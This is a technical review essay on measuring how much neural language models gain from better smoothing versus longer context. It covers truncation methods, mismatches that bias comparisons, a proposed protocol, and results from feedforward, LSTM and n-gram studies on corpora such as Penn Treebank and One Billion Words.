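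The truncation loss is too high if the network has rarely been trained on short inputs. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) fed a trained LSTM only the last n words at test time. An LSTM that normally carries its state across a whole text is rarely trained to predict from an empty state and four words. The researchers describe their losses as upper bounds that would probably be lower if the network had also been trained on such inputs. This was fine for their purpose, because they wanted to know how much context an ordinary LSTM uses, not how much any LSTM would need.

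With transformers, position numbering matters too. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid the earlier tokens but kept the original position numbers. They looked for the shortest context that still gave a confident, correct prediction, and in long documents the last 96 tokens were enough in 75–80% of cases. They included only tokens that the model already predicted correctly and confidently, so the result can't be converted into a loss at window 96. Keeping the old numbers also creates an input that ordinary training doesn't contain, such as a token at position 6,000 with nothing before position 5,968. Hiding tokens works only if they are hidden from every position in the window, because otherwise the other positions can pass their content to the last one.

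The alternative is to number positions in the truncated text from one. Many transformers train on blocks cut from the middle of longer texts, so for these models the truncated text resembles the start of a training block. The truncation loss is then the position loss measured at every point in the text.

The remaining problem is that the network has to predict from all context lengths at once. Cagnetta and colleagues write its training loss as the average over every length up to the maximum. With blocks of 1,024 tokens, predictions from eight tokens or fewer make up only 0.8% of that average, so training does little to improve them. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) tested this by training some transformers on contexts of 1,024 tokens and others on contexts of eight. On the earliest tokens, even modestly sized eight-token models could beat the largest 1,024-token ones, because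 they could devote all their capacity to short contexts.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured position losses for four models on web text. Three agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, but below 100 characters the models differed a lot. If all the models were close to H_k at short lengths, they should agree there too. Tokenizer differences may explain part of the disagreement, but the models probably also predict less well from short contexts than they could.

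Position losses also depend on where the passages start. If each passage starts at the top of a document, the fifth token always belongs to a title, a dateline or an opening sentence. This could bias the loss downward, because standard openings are easy to predict, or upward, because first mentions of names are hard to predict. Scheibner and colleagues varied the starting point by removing between 0 and 100 characters from the start of each passage. At four to five characters per token, this moves the start by 25 tokens at most, so their short contexts still come from near the top of the document.

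### How much retraining changes the answer

O'Connor and Andreas compared changing the context during both training and testing with changing it only during testing. They trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on WikiText-103. Each network received 512 tokens of distant context, then made its predictions in up to 512 tokens of ordinary text that followed. In each experiment they altered the distant context in one way, such as by deleting everything except the nouns, and trained a new network on text altered in the same way.

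They scored each change by how much of the distant context's usable information it removed. A score of 0% means the network does as well as one with the intact context, and 100% means it does no better than one without any distant context. For predictions in the first 256 tokens after the altered text, keeping only the nouns removed 20% of the usable information, keeping only the nouns and verbs removed 13%, and shuffling all the words removed 41%.

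They then trained one network on intact text and altered the distant context only at test time. During training, they had sometimes replaced this context with padding so that missing context would be familiar to the network. Deleting words did much more damage than before, even for deletions that had removed almost no usable information when the networks were trained on the altered text. Mild shuffling, such as reordering three-word groups within a sentence, had a fairly small effect under both methods.

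Networks retrained without the function words can do nearly as well, so most of the damage at test time came from giving the networks a kind of text they hadn't been trained on. With only the test-time results, a researcher might conclude that "the" and "of" carry important information from hundreds of tokens back. Cutting a network's context to four words only at test time can mislead in the same way, because errors caused by the network's lack of training on short inputs are then attributed to the missing words.

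If training a separate network for every window takes too much compute, training one network on randomly shortened contexts is a reasonable compromise. But that network has to divide its capacity among many context lengths.

The study doesn't provide a loss for any short window. Its network without distant context made each prediction from between 0 and 512 tokens, because making many predictions at once took much less compute. For predictions 256 to 512 tokens after the altered text, networks given only the content words did better than the network given the full text. Deleting words can't add information, so the full-context network must have had a higher estimation error. O'Connor and Andreas suspect that it overfitted, which would make the measured context gain too small.

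### What has to match

The three models should be as alike as possible except in their estimation method and window. Any other difference can bias the comparison, in a direction that depends on which model it favors.

| Mismatch | Smoothing gain | Context gain |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly tuned n-gram model | Too large | No change |
| Poorly tuned or undersized control | Too small | Too large |
| More training text for the full-context network only | No change | Too large |
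| More training text for both networks | Too large | Unclear |
| Smaller vocabulary for both networks | Too large | Unclear |
| Same k, but word pieces for both networks and whole words for the n-gram model | Usually too small | Usually too large |
| Only the full-context network can use words from the previous sentence | No change | Too large |
| Both networks can use the previous sentence, but the n-gram model can't | Too large | No change |
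| Control tested in separate blocks, the others with all the context they can use | Too small | Too large |

All three models need to be trained on the same text, and embeddings from a network trained elsewhere count as extra text. If both networks get more text than the n-gram model, the measured smoothing gain will be too large. The effect on the context gain depends on which network benefits more from the extra text.

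**Vocabulary.** Word-level models replace every word outside their vocabulary with one "unknown" symbol. On the Penn Treebank, with its vocabulary of 10,000 words, Chelba and colleagues report that this affects 5.8% of the test tokens. Such a common symbol is much easier to predict than the rare words it replaces. If a model's average loss on the symbol is 3 nats, while a model with a full vocabulary averages 11 nats on the actual words, the smaller vocabulary lowers the loss by 8 × 0.058 = 0.46 nats per token without any better prediction. Perplexity calculations usually include the unknown symbol, but it matters most that all three models replace the same words.

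A window of k word pieces usually covers less text than the k-word window of an n-gram model, and the two models' losses per token aren't comparable. Dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters makes the losses comparable but doesn't equalize the windows. The easiest solution is to count n-grams over the network's own tokens.

The two networks should have about the same number of parameters, but it may be impossible to match their compute too. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, transformers that reuse the same parameters in several layers did slightly better than standard ones of equal size but slightly worse at equal compute, so the choice of what to match can change which model does better. A fixed-window network needs more compute per prediction because it recomputes its states. If it is limited to the full-context network's training compute, it may stop training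 too early. It is better to train both until their loss on validation text (held-out text for choosing settings) stops falling.

Using the same architecture for both networks shows how much that architecture gains from longer context, but it may work poorly with short windows. Sun and Iyyer found that their feedforward network did better than a transformer of the same size when both had fewer than 20 tokens of context. If the control is a transformer, some of its weakness at short windows would be counted as context gain. Any model restricted to k tokens is a legitimate control, and the one with the lowest loss is closest to H_k. If a different architecture has lower loss with the same window, it is worth reporting the context gain with both controls.

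Chelba and colleagues tuned their fixed-window LSTM on the Penn Treebank, but on the One Billion Word Benchmark they reused the settings of the full-context LSTM, which they note may have made the results slightly worse. Dauphin and colleagues tried several combinations of depth and kernel width for each window and kept the best, which is fairer to short windows. The n-gram model should be tuned as carefully. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports that the loss varies by about 0.05 nats between training runs, so a smaller gain from a single pair of runs is weak evidence of a real improvement.

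N-gram models often treat each sentence separately and pad the missing context at its start. Sentences in the Penn Treebank have about 21 tokens, so with a window of four, nearly a fifth of all predictions have less than a full window. For the full-context LSTM of Chelba and colleagues, resetting the state at each sentence raised the perplexity from 84 to 95, or the loss by 0.12 nats per token. If only the full-context network can use the previous sentence, this whole difference counts as a benefit of longer context, including the part that comes from words within the last k tokens.

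**Blocks or sliding windows.** The cheapest way to test a transformer is to cut the test text into separate blocks. In a block of 32 tokens, the first prediction has one token of context and only the last has 32, so half of the predictions have 16 tokens or fewer. A sliding window gives every prediction the full context, apart from those at the start of the text. Press and colleagues trained the same transformer with different input lengths and tested it both ways on WikiText-103:

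| Input length | Perplexity in blocks | Perplexity with a sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 35.37 | 24.98 |
| 3,072 | 18.65 | 17.92 |
| Difference in loss | 0.64 nats | 0.33 nats |

Nearly half of the apparent benefit of the longer input disappears when both models always have their full context. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) found the same effect in a model that seemed to improve when tested on longer inputs than it was trained on. Most of the improvement came from having fewer tokens near the start of a block. Testing in blocks is still common. According to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), the evaluation tool lm-eval does it to save compute and keep results comparable.

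Even 24.98 is probably higher than a proper control would score. The 32-token transformer also trained in blocks, so only one in 32 of its training predictions had the full window.

### A protocol

1. Choose one training text, one validation text and one test text. Use the same tokens, vocabulary, unknown-word rule and treatment of sentence boundaries for all the models.
2. Choose several windows, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens. Make one list of test tokens that have at least 16 tokens before them in the same document, and score every model on exactly this list.
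3. For each k, train n-gram models up to length k + 1 with Kneser-Ney smoothing. Tune the discounts on the validation text and keep the best model. A shorter n-gram model is allowed, since it also stays within the window.
4. For each k, train a network from scratch in which every prediction uses exactly k tokens. Tune it separately for each window. Try a feedforward network as well as the architecture of the full-context network.
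5. Check for leaks by replacing the tokens before the window with random ones. The predicted probabilities should stay the same, apart from rounding errors.
6. Train the full-context network on the same text with as much tuning. Test it with a sliding window, so that every scored token has plenty of context where the document provides it.
7. Give the full-context network only the last k tokens and measure its truncation loss. If this is lower than the control's loss, the control is badly trained. The same is true if the n-gram model beats the control, or if a control with a shorter window does.
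8. Repeat the training with at least three random seeds. Report the losses of all the models in nats with their spread, as well as the two gains, and add the loss of an n-gram model with a longer window so that readers can calculate the interaction.

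## Feedforward networks against counts

Feedforward networks have a fixed window, so the early papers on neural language models already compare count-based models with fixed-window networks. The researchers mostly wanted to know whether a network was worth its extra computation in a speech recogniser or a translation system, and none of them followed the whole protocol above. Their perplexities are now outdated, but some of the comparisons still support conclusions about smoothing and context.

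### The 2003 network

The network of Bengio and colleagues makes each prediction in four steps. With k preceding words w₁ (the nearest) to w_k:

x = [C(w₁), C(w₂), …, C(w_k)]

a = tanh(d + Hx)

y = b + Wx + Ua

P(j | w₁ … w_k) = exp(y_j) / Σ_i exp(y_i)

In the first line, C is the table of embeddings and x is the joined vector. All positions share the same table, but each has its own place in x, so the network can distinguish "dog bites" from "bites dog". In the second line, the matrix H forms weighted sums of the entries of x, the vector d shifts these sums, and tanh maps each one into the range from −1 to 1. The outputs of tanh are the hidden units.

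The third line computes a score for every word in the vocabulary. The vector b holds a starting score for each word, U adds the influence of the hidden units, and W adds an optional direct influence of the embeddings. The last line applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive probabilities that sum to one.

Without the hidden units, each preceding word would add a fixed amount to every score, whatever the other words were. The tanh step lets the effect of one word depend on the others.

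The largest network in the paper had a window of five words, embeddings of 100 numbers, 60 hidden units and a vocabulary of 17,964 words. It had 11.9 million parameters, while a full table of six-word sequences over the same vocabulary would need about 3 × 10^25 entries. The network was still slow because it had to score every word in the vocabulary for each prediction, which took 99.7% of the computation.

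Training adjusts the parameters after each word of the text. For the scores, the direction of the adjustment is

∂ log P(next word) / ∂y_j = t_j − P(j)

where t_j is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for every other word. The score of the actual word goes up, by more if its probability was low, and every other score goes down in proportion to its probability. The same signal then passes back through U, W and H to the embeddings of the words in the window.

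### Brown and AP News

Bengio and colleagues tested the network on two collections of text. One was the Brown corpus, which has about 1.2 million words from many kinds of English writing, and they trained on the first 800,000. They merged all words that occurred three times or fewer into one symbol, which left a vocabulary of 16,383.

They compared the network with Kneser-Ney models and with class-based n-grams. The networks in this table all have 50 hidden units and embeddings of 30 numbers:

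| Preceding words | Kneser-Ney | Best class-based n-gram | Network | Network mixed with a trigram model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 323 | 312 | 293 | 270 |
| 4 | 321 | 312 | 279 | 259 |

The smoothing gain over Kneser-Ney is 0.10 nats with two preceding words and 0.14 nats with four. Over the class-based models, the gain is 0.06 and 0.11 nats, so the network learned more than word classes. The comparisons are fair because the models use the same text, vocabulary and window.

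Two more words of context lowered the network's loss by 0.05 nats and the Kneser-Ney model's by less than 0.01. This positive interaction is consistent with better smoothing making distant words more useful. However, the network was trained only once for each window size, and the losses of much later networks can vary by 0.05 nats between runs, so the smoothing gain is better supported than the interaction.

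The smoothing gain the paper reports depends heavily on the network. A four-word network with larger embeddings and 50 hidden units reached a perplexity of 268. The same network without hidden units reached only 310, little better than the class-based n-grams. Removing the hidden units reduces the smoothing gain over Kneser-Ney from 0.18 to 0.03 nats, so a researcher who had tried only the simpler network could easily have concluded that smoothing hardly matters.

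The best n-gram model in the paper had a perplexity of 312, and the network alone had 276. The paper's headline result, that the n-gram model's perplexity was 24% higher than the network's, instead compares 312 with 252, the perplexity of a mixture that weights a network and a trigram model equally.

The mixture is still a fixed-window model, since neither component uses anything beyond the last four words. Its loss is 0.09 nats lower than the network's, so the network alone is at least 0.09 nats above the floor H₄, up to sampling error from the finite test text.

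The second collection, from the Associated Press (AP) news agency, was larger, with 14 million words for training:

| Model | Preceding words | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney | 2 | 127 |
| Kneser-Ney | 3 | 119 |
| Kneser-Ney | 4 | 117 |
| Network mixed with a trigram model | 5 | 109 |

On AP News, the best n-gram model is 0.07 nats worse than the network mixed with a trigram model, but the gap can't be attributed to better smoothing alone. The network had one more word of context, and the paper gives no score for the network without the trigram model. On Brown, mixing lowered the perplexity of networks with hidden units by between 4% and 9%. If mixing helped as much on AP News, the network alone would have had a perplexity between 114 and 119, about the same as the best n-gram model.

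That network may also have been undertrained. Training made only five passes through the text, which took three weeks on 40 processors, and ended with no sign of overfitting. So the AP News result is compatible with no smoothing gain, a small one, or a larger one that longer training would have revealed.

### Too small an n?

Nine years later, Le and colleagues asked directly how much the distant words helped. They had far more text, about 2.5 billion words of French, for training language models for English-to-French translation.

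Their count baseline was strong. They divided the text by date and genre, trained a separate 4-gram model with Kneser-Ney smoothing on each part, and mixed several of these models with weights tuned on a development text. They didn't discard rare sequences to save memory.

The networks had embeddings of 500 numbers and two hidden layers. To avoid scoring a very large vocabulary at every step, they arranged the words in a tree, so that the network predicts a class, then narrower classes, then the word. Each pass of training used a fresh sample of 50 to 140 million words, three quarters of it recent news. The perplexities are for three years of news test sets:

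| Model | Preceding words | Perplexity | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed 4-gram counts | 3 | 90 | 4.50 |
| 4-gram network | 3 | 92 | 4.52 |
| 6-gram network | 5 | 82 | 4.41 |
| 8-gram network | 7 | 78 | 4.36 |
| 10-gram network | 9 | 77 | 4.34 |
| Recurrent network | Whole sentence so far | 81 | 4.39 |

With three preceding words, the network was slightly worse than the counts. Its advantage came entirely from longer windows, and mostly from adding the fourth and fifth words back. Extending the window from seven words to nine gained only 0.01 nats, and removing the limit gained nothing.

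Le and colleagues concluded that the main problem with conventional n-gram models is that people use too small an n, not that the models make the Markov assumption. They thought this assumption was reasonable for most dependencies within a sentence when n is about 10.

A second experiment supported the same conclusion. It used a network in which each hidden unit responded only to the preceding word with the strongest influence on it. The nearest word was selected more than 35% of the time, and the words seven to nine places back about 2.5% each. These figures measure influence inside one network, and a word that is rarely selected can still matter a lot when it is.

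The advice to use a larger n can't be meant for current count models. The paper reports that going from 4-grams to 5-grams gains almost nothing with counts, even in very large speech recognition systems. The extra words improve a network by 0.18 nats and a table of counts by perhaps a tenth of that or less. So n is too small because the smoothing is too poor for a larger n to help, and the paper's abstract calls for better estimation methods for long windows. The result requires both better smoothing and longer context, although the order of the comparison makes context appear responsible for all of it.

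Better smoothing could still help at three words, despite the near tie. Because the two models had the same window, the tie suggests that their estimation errors were about equal, but both errors could be large. On Brown, a network and a trigram model made different mistakes, which is why mixing them helped. The translation results hint at the same effect. Replacing the counts with the 4-gram network lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 31.3 to 31.1, while using both raised it to 31.5. The differences are small, and Le and colleagues report no perplexity for a mixture.

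The baseline also makes the tie hard to interpret. It was a mixture of several models tuned to the right kind of news, and it used the full text, while the network used samples. Those samples favoured recent news, so the network had some similar help. A plain 4-gram model trained on the pooled text would probably have done worse than 90, which would have made the smoothing gain positive. The tie is good evidence that a 2012 network could not easily improve on very good counts from billions of words, but it does not show that smoothing doesn't matter.

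The recurrent network is the weakest part of the case. To make training eight times faster, Le and colleagues cut off the recurrence after about nine words, then copied the parameters into a truly recurrent network for testing. Words further back than the cut-off therefore had no influence on what the network learned, and the histories in testing were longer than those in training.

The lowest possible loss for a network that can use the whole sentence so far is no higher than for one that can use only nine words. The recurrent network's loss was 0.05 nats higher than the 10-gram network's, so its estimation error must have been higher by at least that much. Le and colleagues called the result surprising and suspected that the recurrent network's depth made it hard to train on so much text. They also mention that Mikolov had told them that a recurrent network did better than the 10-gram network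 on a small collection of *Wall Street Journal* text.

So the table gives good evidence that the fourth to ninth words back are useful, but very little about words further back. The levelling-off between seven and nine words, like the plateau in Goodman's long n-grams, may be due more to the estimator than to the text.

### Counts from sixty times more text

In 2013 Sundermeyer, Oparin and colleagues compared feedforward and recurrent networks on French speech recognition in *Comparison of Feedforward and Recurrent Neural Network Language Models*. They objected that the recurrent network of Le and colleagues had depended on several approximations. They also objected that, in a comparison on about 24 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* that had favoured recurrent networks, the recurrent network had used the full vocabulary and the feedforward network only the most frequent words.

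They trained a feedforward network and an LSTM on the same 27 million words, and lengthened the feedforward network's window until it stopped improving, at seven words. The count model had 1.6 billion words, about sixty times as many:

| Model | Training words | Perplexity alone | Mixed with the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney counts | 1.6 billion | 122.0 | |
| 8-gram feedforward network | 27 million | 146.9 | 106.9 |
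| LSTM | 27 million | 124.6 | 97.4 |

Putting these three numbers into the formula for splitting the gap gives a smoothing gain of −0.19 nats and a context gain of 0.16 nats. But the counts had sixty times as much training text, which lowers their estimation error by an unknown amount, so this table can't be used to determine the smoothing gain for equal text, or even its sign. The figures therefore don't show that networks smooth worse than counts and make up for it with longer context.

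The mismatch in training data was reasonable for the study's purpose, because networks were too slow to train on 1.6 billion words, count models were not, and a speech recogniser should use whatever works. The comparison is still informative, since the mismatch favours only the count models. The LSTM came within 0.02 nats of them with about a sixtieth of the text, so it must have got much more out of each word. The factor of sixty overstates this advantage, because the LSTM's 27 million words came from the same kind of source as the test text, and much of the larger collection may not have.

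The comparison between the two networks is fairer because they had the same training text. The LSTM was better by 0.16 nats. It could use words more than seven places back, but as a different kind of network it may also have made better use of the nearest seven. A feedforward network with three preceding words had a perplexity only four points higher than the one with seven, a difference of about 0.03 nats. This points to the second explanation, because it would be odd if the words four to seven places back were worth 0.03 nats and everything before them five times as much, though previous sentences may have helped the LSTM. Only an LSTM restricted to seven words could settle this.

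Mixing each network with the counts cuts the LSTM's lead over the feedforward network from 0.16 to 0.09 nats. The counts use only a short window of context, so some of the lead probably came from words that the feedforward network predicted badly and the counts predicted well from nearby context. But averaging two models with the same third model tends to narrow the gap between them anyway, so the 0.07-nat drop is only a rough guide to how much.

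*Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques* (Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues, 2011) collected results from many groups on the Penn Treebank, all with the same training text and vocabulary. A 5-gram model with Kneser-Ney smoothing had a perplexity of 141.2. Two feedforward networks scored 140.2 and 141.8, and a recurrent network simpler than an LSTM scored 124.7.

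Combined with the 5-gram model, the two feedforward networks scored 116.7 and 114.8. Both mixtures did better than the recurrent network, even though they can use only a fixed number of preceding words and the recurrent network has no such limit. The feedforward networks and the counts must therefore each have captured a good deal about short contexts that the other missed. This contradicts what the models' separate scores suggest, which is that a feedforward network smooths no better than counts and that the recurrent network's whole advantage comes from longer context.

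With the same 5-gram model mixed in, the recurrent network reached a perplexity of 105.7, and its lead over the feedforward networks shrank from 0.12–0.13 nats to 0.08–0.10. The paper doesn't give the feedforward networks' context windows, so even this smaller lead can't be attributed to words beyond a particular distance.

### Learning from a network with more context

Several of these results suggest that feedforward networks stayed well above the floor for their window. *Prediction of LSTM-RNN Full Context States as a Subtask* (Irie, Lei and colleagues, 2018) provides more direct evidence, although its aim was to improve short-window networks because they fit easily into the search procedure of a conventional speech recogniser.

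They first trained an LSTM in the ordinary way, with access to the full context. Then they trained feedforward networks with windows of four and nine words to imitate it. This is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns from the outputs of a teacher network. The student never receives words from before its window, in training or testing.

In the more successful of two versions, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. In terms of the training rule above, the target t_j is no longer 1 for the actual next word and 0 for the rest. It becomes

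λ × (teacher's probability for word j) + (1 − λ) × t_j

with λ at 0.4 for the four-word network and 0.5 for the nine-word one. (In practice the networks predicted a word class first and then a word, with a target of this kind for each step.) In the other version, the student's last hidden layer learns to reproduce the LSTM's internal state.

Irie (2020), in *Advancing Neural Language Modeling in Automatic Speech Recognition*, gives the full results on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. These are perplexities on one of the test sets, for students that matched the teacher's probabilities:

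| Model | Preceding words | Each sentence separate | Sentences joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney counts | 3 | 65.3 | |
| Network, ordinary training | 4 | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| Network, imitation | 4 | 54.9 | 51.9 |
| Network, ordinary training | 9 | 55.4 | 51.8 |
| Network, imitation | 9 | 51.4 | 47.6 |
| LSTM (the teacher) | No fixed limit | 52.4 | 46.0 |

Imitation lowered the loss by about 0.04 nats with a four-word window and by 0.07 to 0.08 nats with a nine-word window. Neither the text nor the window changed within each comparison, so the whole improvement must come from lower estimation error. The network with ordinary training was therefore at least that far above the lowest loss possible with its window.

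It may seem that the teacher smuggles in information from outside the window, but it can't do so. Many different conversations contain the same nine words in a row, and after each the LSTM may make a different prediction. The student receives the same input every time, so the best it can do is learn the average of those predictions. If the teacher were perfect, that average would be

Σ over earlier texts f of P(f | last k words) × P(next word | f, last k words) = P(next word | last k words)

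A perfect fixed-window network would predict exactly this after ordinary training. Both kinds of training have the same ideal answer, but one gets closer to it.

Imitation probably gets closer because its targets are less noisy. Suppose the training text contains "the meeting starts at" once, followed by "noon". Ordinary training raises the probability of "noon" and lowers that of every other word, including "ten" and "nine". An LSTM teacher that has learned how people talk about times might give all three a reasonable probability, so the student learns about all of them from a single example. If the teacher learned from the same text as the student, imitation makes better use of that text without adding any new text to the comparison.

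With sentences joined, replacing ordinary training with imitation cut the gap between the nine-word network and the LSTM from 0.12 nats to 0.03. About 70% of the apparent gain from words more than nine places back was therefore due to a weakness of the control. For the four-word network, the gap fell by about a quarter, from 0.16 to 0.12 nats.

The nine-word student did better than its LSTM teacher when each sentence was scored separately. But that comparison put the LSTM at a disadvantage, because it had trained on joined sentences, and Irie later found that such a mismatch between training and testing matters a lot. The results on joined sentences are the fairer test of context.

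Irie and his colleagues considered the gains for the four-word network marginal, and in speech recognition they were. The difference between the two windows could be explained by estimation error growing with the window, which would give a good teacher more to correct. Learning only from the teacher (λ = 1) helped the nine-word network but left the four-word network worse than ordinary training did.

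The students may still have been above their floors. Irie also tried a small convolutional network with four preceding words, which scored 55.9 after ordinary training, compared with 57.0 for the feedforward network. After imitation, they scored 55.0 and 54.9 respectively. The similar scores could mean that both networks were close to H₄, but they also shared a teacher, whose errors would limit both. Both networks were small by later standards, with a few layers each, compared with 16 in Sun and Iyyer's feedforward network.

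## Recurrent networks cut to a fixed number of words

A feedforward network is an awkward control for an LSTM because the two differ in design as well as window length. An LSTM that sees only the last few words avoids this problem. Chelba and colleagues tested one on two corpora in 2017. Better smoothing accounted for most of the network's advantage over count-based models on the small corpus, but none of it on the large one.

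### The LSTM n-gram

A simple recurrent network keeps a vector of numbers, its state, and recomputes it after every word:

s_t = tanh(R[s_{t−1}, x_t] + b)

Here x_t is the embedding of the current word, s_{t−1} is the previous state, and R and b are learned. The network must carry any information about earlier words through this step at every new word. The gradient passes back through the same steps and tends to shrink or grow very large, so the network learns little from distant words.

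An LSTM adds a second vector, the cell c_t, which changes in a gentler way:

c_t = f_t × c_{t−1} + i_t × g_t

h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)

The vector g_t holds new content, and h_t is the output that the next layer uses. The gates f_t, i_t and o_t contain numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current word and its previous output. They control how much of the old cell to keep, how much new content to add and how much of the cell to output. If f_t is 0.95 at every step, 60% of an entry is left after ten words, compared with 0.1% if f_t is 0.5. The network can therefore learn to keep information about "spaniel" while it reads "by the gate".

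The LSTM n-gram of Chelba and colleagues resets its state before every prediction and uses only the last n − 1 words. It trains under slightly better conditions than the full-context LSTM, because the signal from every prediction passes back through the whole window. In the full-context LSTM, the signal stops at the left edge of each segment of text (35 words long on the small corpus and 20 on the large one), so words near the start of a segment get little training signal from distant words.

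Chelba and colleagues also tried two kinds of training target: the single word that came next, which is the usual choice, and the distribution of all the words that followed the same context in the training text. If "party on" comes before "Monday" three times and "Friday" once, each occurrence has a distribution target of 0.75 for "Monday" and 0.25 for "Friday". The total loss over the four occurrences is the same as with single words, but the training steps are less noisy. Distribution targets lowered the LSTM 5-gram's perplexity from 106 to 103 on the small corpus but did not help the 9-gram, which went from 93 to 94. Most eight-word contexts occur only once, and for those the two targets are identical. The figures below are for single-word targets unless stated otherwise.

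### Why Kneser-Ney stops improving at n = 5

The small corpus was the Penn Treebank. Interpolated Kneser-Ney smoothing had a perplexity of 143 there with four preceding words and 143 again with eight. To explain this, Chelba and colleagues measured what percentage of the n-grams in the test text also occur in the training text:

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
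| Coverage (%) | 100 | 81 | 42 | 18 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

A 6-gram model can improve on a 5-gram model only if the five words before the prediction occur together in the training text. Five-word sequences have a coverage of 8.6%, so for more than 90% of predictions the fifth word back makes almost no difference. Even when the sequence does occur, it usually occurs only once, and Kneser-Ney smoothing rightly gives little weight to a single count.

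These figures leave out sequences that extend back past the start of a sentence. If padding symbols fill the missing positions, as they did in the count models, coverage is 16.5% at n = 5 and still 11.5% at n = 9. But the extra matches are sentence openings, where a longer sequence adds only padding.

Katz smoothing got worse with the longer window, with perplexity rising from 167 to 182. The LSTM n-gram, which doesn't need exact matches, improved from 106 to 93.

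### The split depends on the order

These results fill in all four combinations of estimator and window. The losses are in nats, with perplexities in brackets:

| | 4 preceding words | 8 preceding words |
|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney | 4.96 (143) | 4.96 (143) |
| LSTM n-gram | 4.66 (106) | 4.53 (93) |

The gap from the top left to the bottom right is 0.43 nats. If we change the estimator first, better smoothing contributes 0.30 nats and the four extra words contribute 0.13. If we change the window first, the extra words contribute nothing and better smoothing contributes all 0.43. The interaction is 0.13 nats, and averaging the two orders gives 0.36 for smoothing and 0.07 for the extra words.

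With this pair of windows, better smoothing accounts for the larger part of the gain in either order, and the orders differ only in whether the extra words account for any of it.

The full-context LSTM had a perplexity of 95 when it started each sentence with an empty state, as the n-gram models did. It was 0.11 nats better than the LSTM 5-gram, slightly worse than the 9-gram, and 0.05 nats worse than the LSTM 13-gram, which reached 90. Like the recurrent network of Le and colleagues, it must have had a higher estimation error than the fixed-window models that beat it. Its settings came from a published tutorial in which the state carries over between sentences, which may partly explain this.

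The full-context LSTM improved to a perplexity of 84 with the state carried over. Chelba and colleagues also let the windows of the LSTM n-grams run across sentence boundaries, and the 13-gram then scored 91, or 87 with the distributions as targets. The full-context LSTM was better than these by 0.08 and 0.04 nats.

The better estimate of the gain from earlier sentences is probably 0.07 nats, which comes from comparing the best result within sentences, 90, with the best result across them, 84. The drop from 95 to 84 would give 0.12 nats, but the 95 is too high, since a network with less context reached 90.

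### The same window with a different network

Chelba and colleagues trained other networks with the same windows on the Penn Treebank:

| Network | 4 preceding words | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 128 | 126 | 127 |
| Simple recurrent | | 131 | |
| LSTM, oldest word first | 106 | 93 | 90 |
| LSTM, newest word first | | 107 | |
| LSTM, both directions | | 102 | |

The gap between Kneser-Ney (perplexity 143) and the full-context LSTM (perplexity 95) is 0.41 nats, which a control limited to the four preceding words can divide between smoothing and context. With the feedforward network as the control, smoothing accounts for 0.11 nats and context for 0.30. With the LSTM 5-gram, smoothing accounts for 0.30 and context for 0.11. Changing the control reverses which factor is larger, even though the text, the window and the two end points are the same.

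The LSTM's result is better because its lower loss is closer to the floor H₄. The feedforward network's loss is at least 0.19 nats above that floor, ignoring sampling error in the test text.

The feedforward network's scores at the longer windows are even more misleading. The LSTM gained 0.16 nats when its window grew from four words to twelve, but the feedforward network gained less than 0.01, so a researcher who had tried only the feedforward network might wrongly conclude that the fifth to twelfth words back are useless. Feedforward networks seem to keep improving with longer windows on other corpora, since according to Irie they can compete with LSTMs if they have a window of more than 20 words.

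Shared weights may partly explain why the LSTM is so much better with the same four words. A feedforward network has separate weights for each position, so it has to learn what "spaniel" implies three words back and then learn it again for four words back. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every position. The gates seem to matter as well, because the simple recurrent network also shares its weights and did no better than the feedforward one. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gates, because the LSTMs could have several layers and Chelba and colleagues trained them with a different algorithm.

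Reading order matters about as much as window length. An LSTM that read the eight words from newest to oldest scored 107, 0.14 nats worse than one that read them in the normal order and no better than one that read only four words in the normal order. The eight words contain the same information in either order, so the whole difference is estimation error. The reversed network has presumably lost some information about the newest word, which usually matters most, by the time it makes its prediction.

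### One Billion Words

The second corpus, the One Billion Word Benchmark, gave quite different results:

| Preceding words | Kneser-Ney | One-layer LSTM | Two-layer LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68 | 70 | 68 |
| 8 | | 54 | 51 |
| 12 | | 49 | 46 |
| Whole sentence so far | | 48 | 43 |

For the one-layer networks, the smoothing gain at four words is −0.03 nats and the context gain is 0.38 nats. For the two-layer networks, the two gains are zero and 0.46 nats. All of the advantage over the 5-gram counts therefore comes with the longer window. Most of it comes from the fifth to twelfth words back, which account for 0.36 nats in the one-layer networks and 0.39 nats in the two-layer networks.

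To change the window first, we would need a count model with a longer window, which Chelba and colleagues don't report for this corpus. If Kneser-Ney smoothing stayed near a perplexity of 68 with twelve words, the one-layer LSTM would be ahead by 0.33 nats at equal windows, and we would attribute nearly the whole gap to better smoothing. Le and colleagues found the same pattern in French, with a tie at three words and a large advantage for the network at longer windows. "It's all context" is therefore a fair summary only if the estimator is changed first.

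Because the benchmark's sentences are in random order, earlier sentences can't help a full-context network predict later ones. Carrying the state across sentence boundaries made the one-layer LSTM slightly worse, at 49 instead of 48. The near tie between a twelve-word window and the full context therefore applies only within sentences, where many predictions have fewer than twelve words before them. In a sentence of 21 tokens, a twelve-word window includes all the preceding words for the first 13 predictions.

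Chelba and colleagues concluded that LSTM language models have a memory of about 9 to 13 words. But adding a second layer increased the benefit of having more than twelve words of context from 0.02 to 0.07 nats, so the length of the memory seems to depend on the network.

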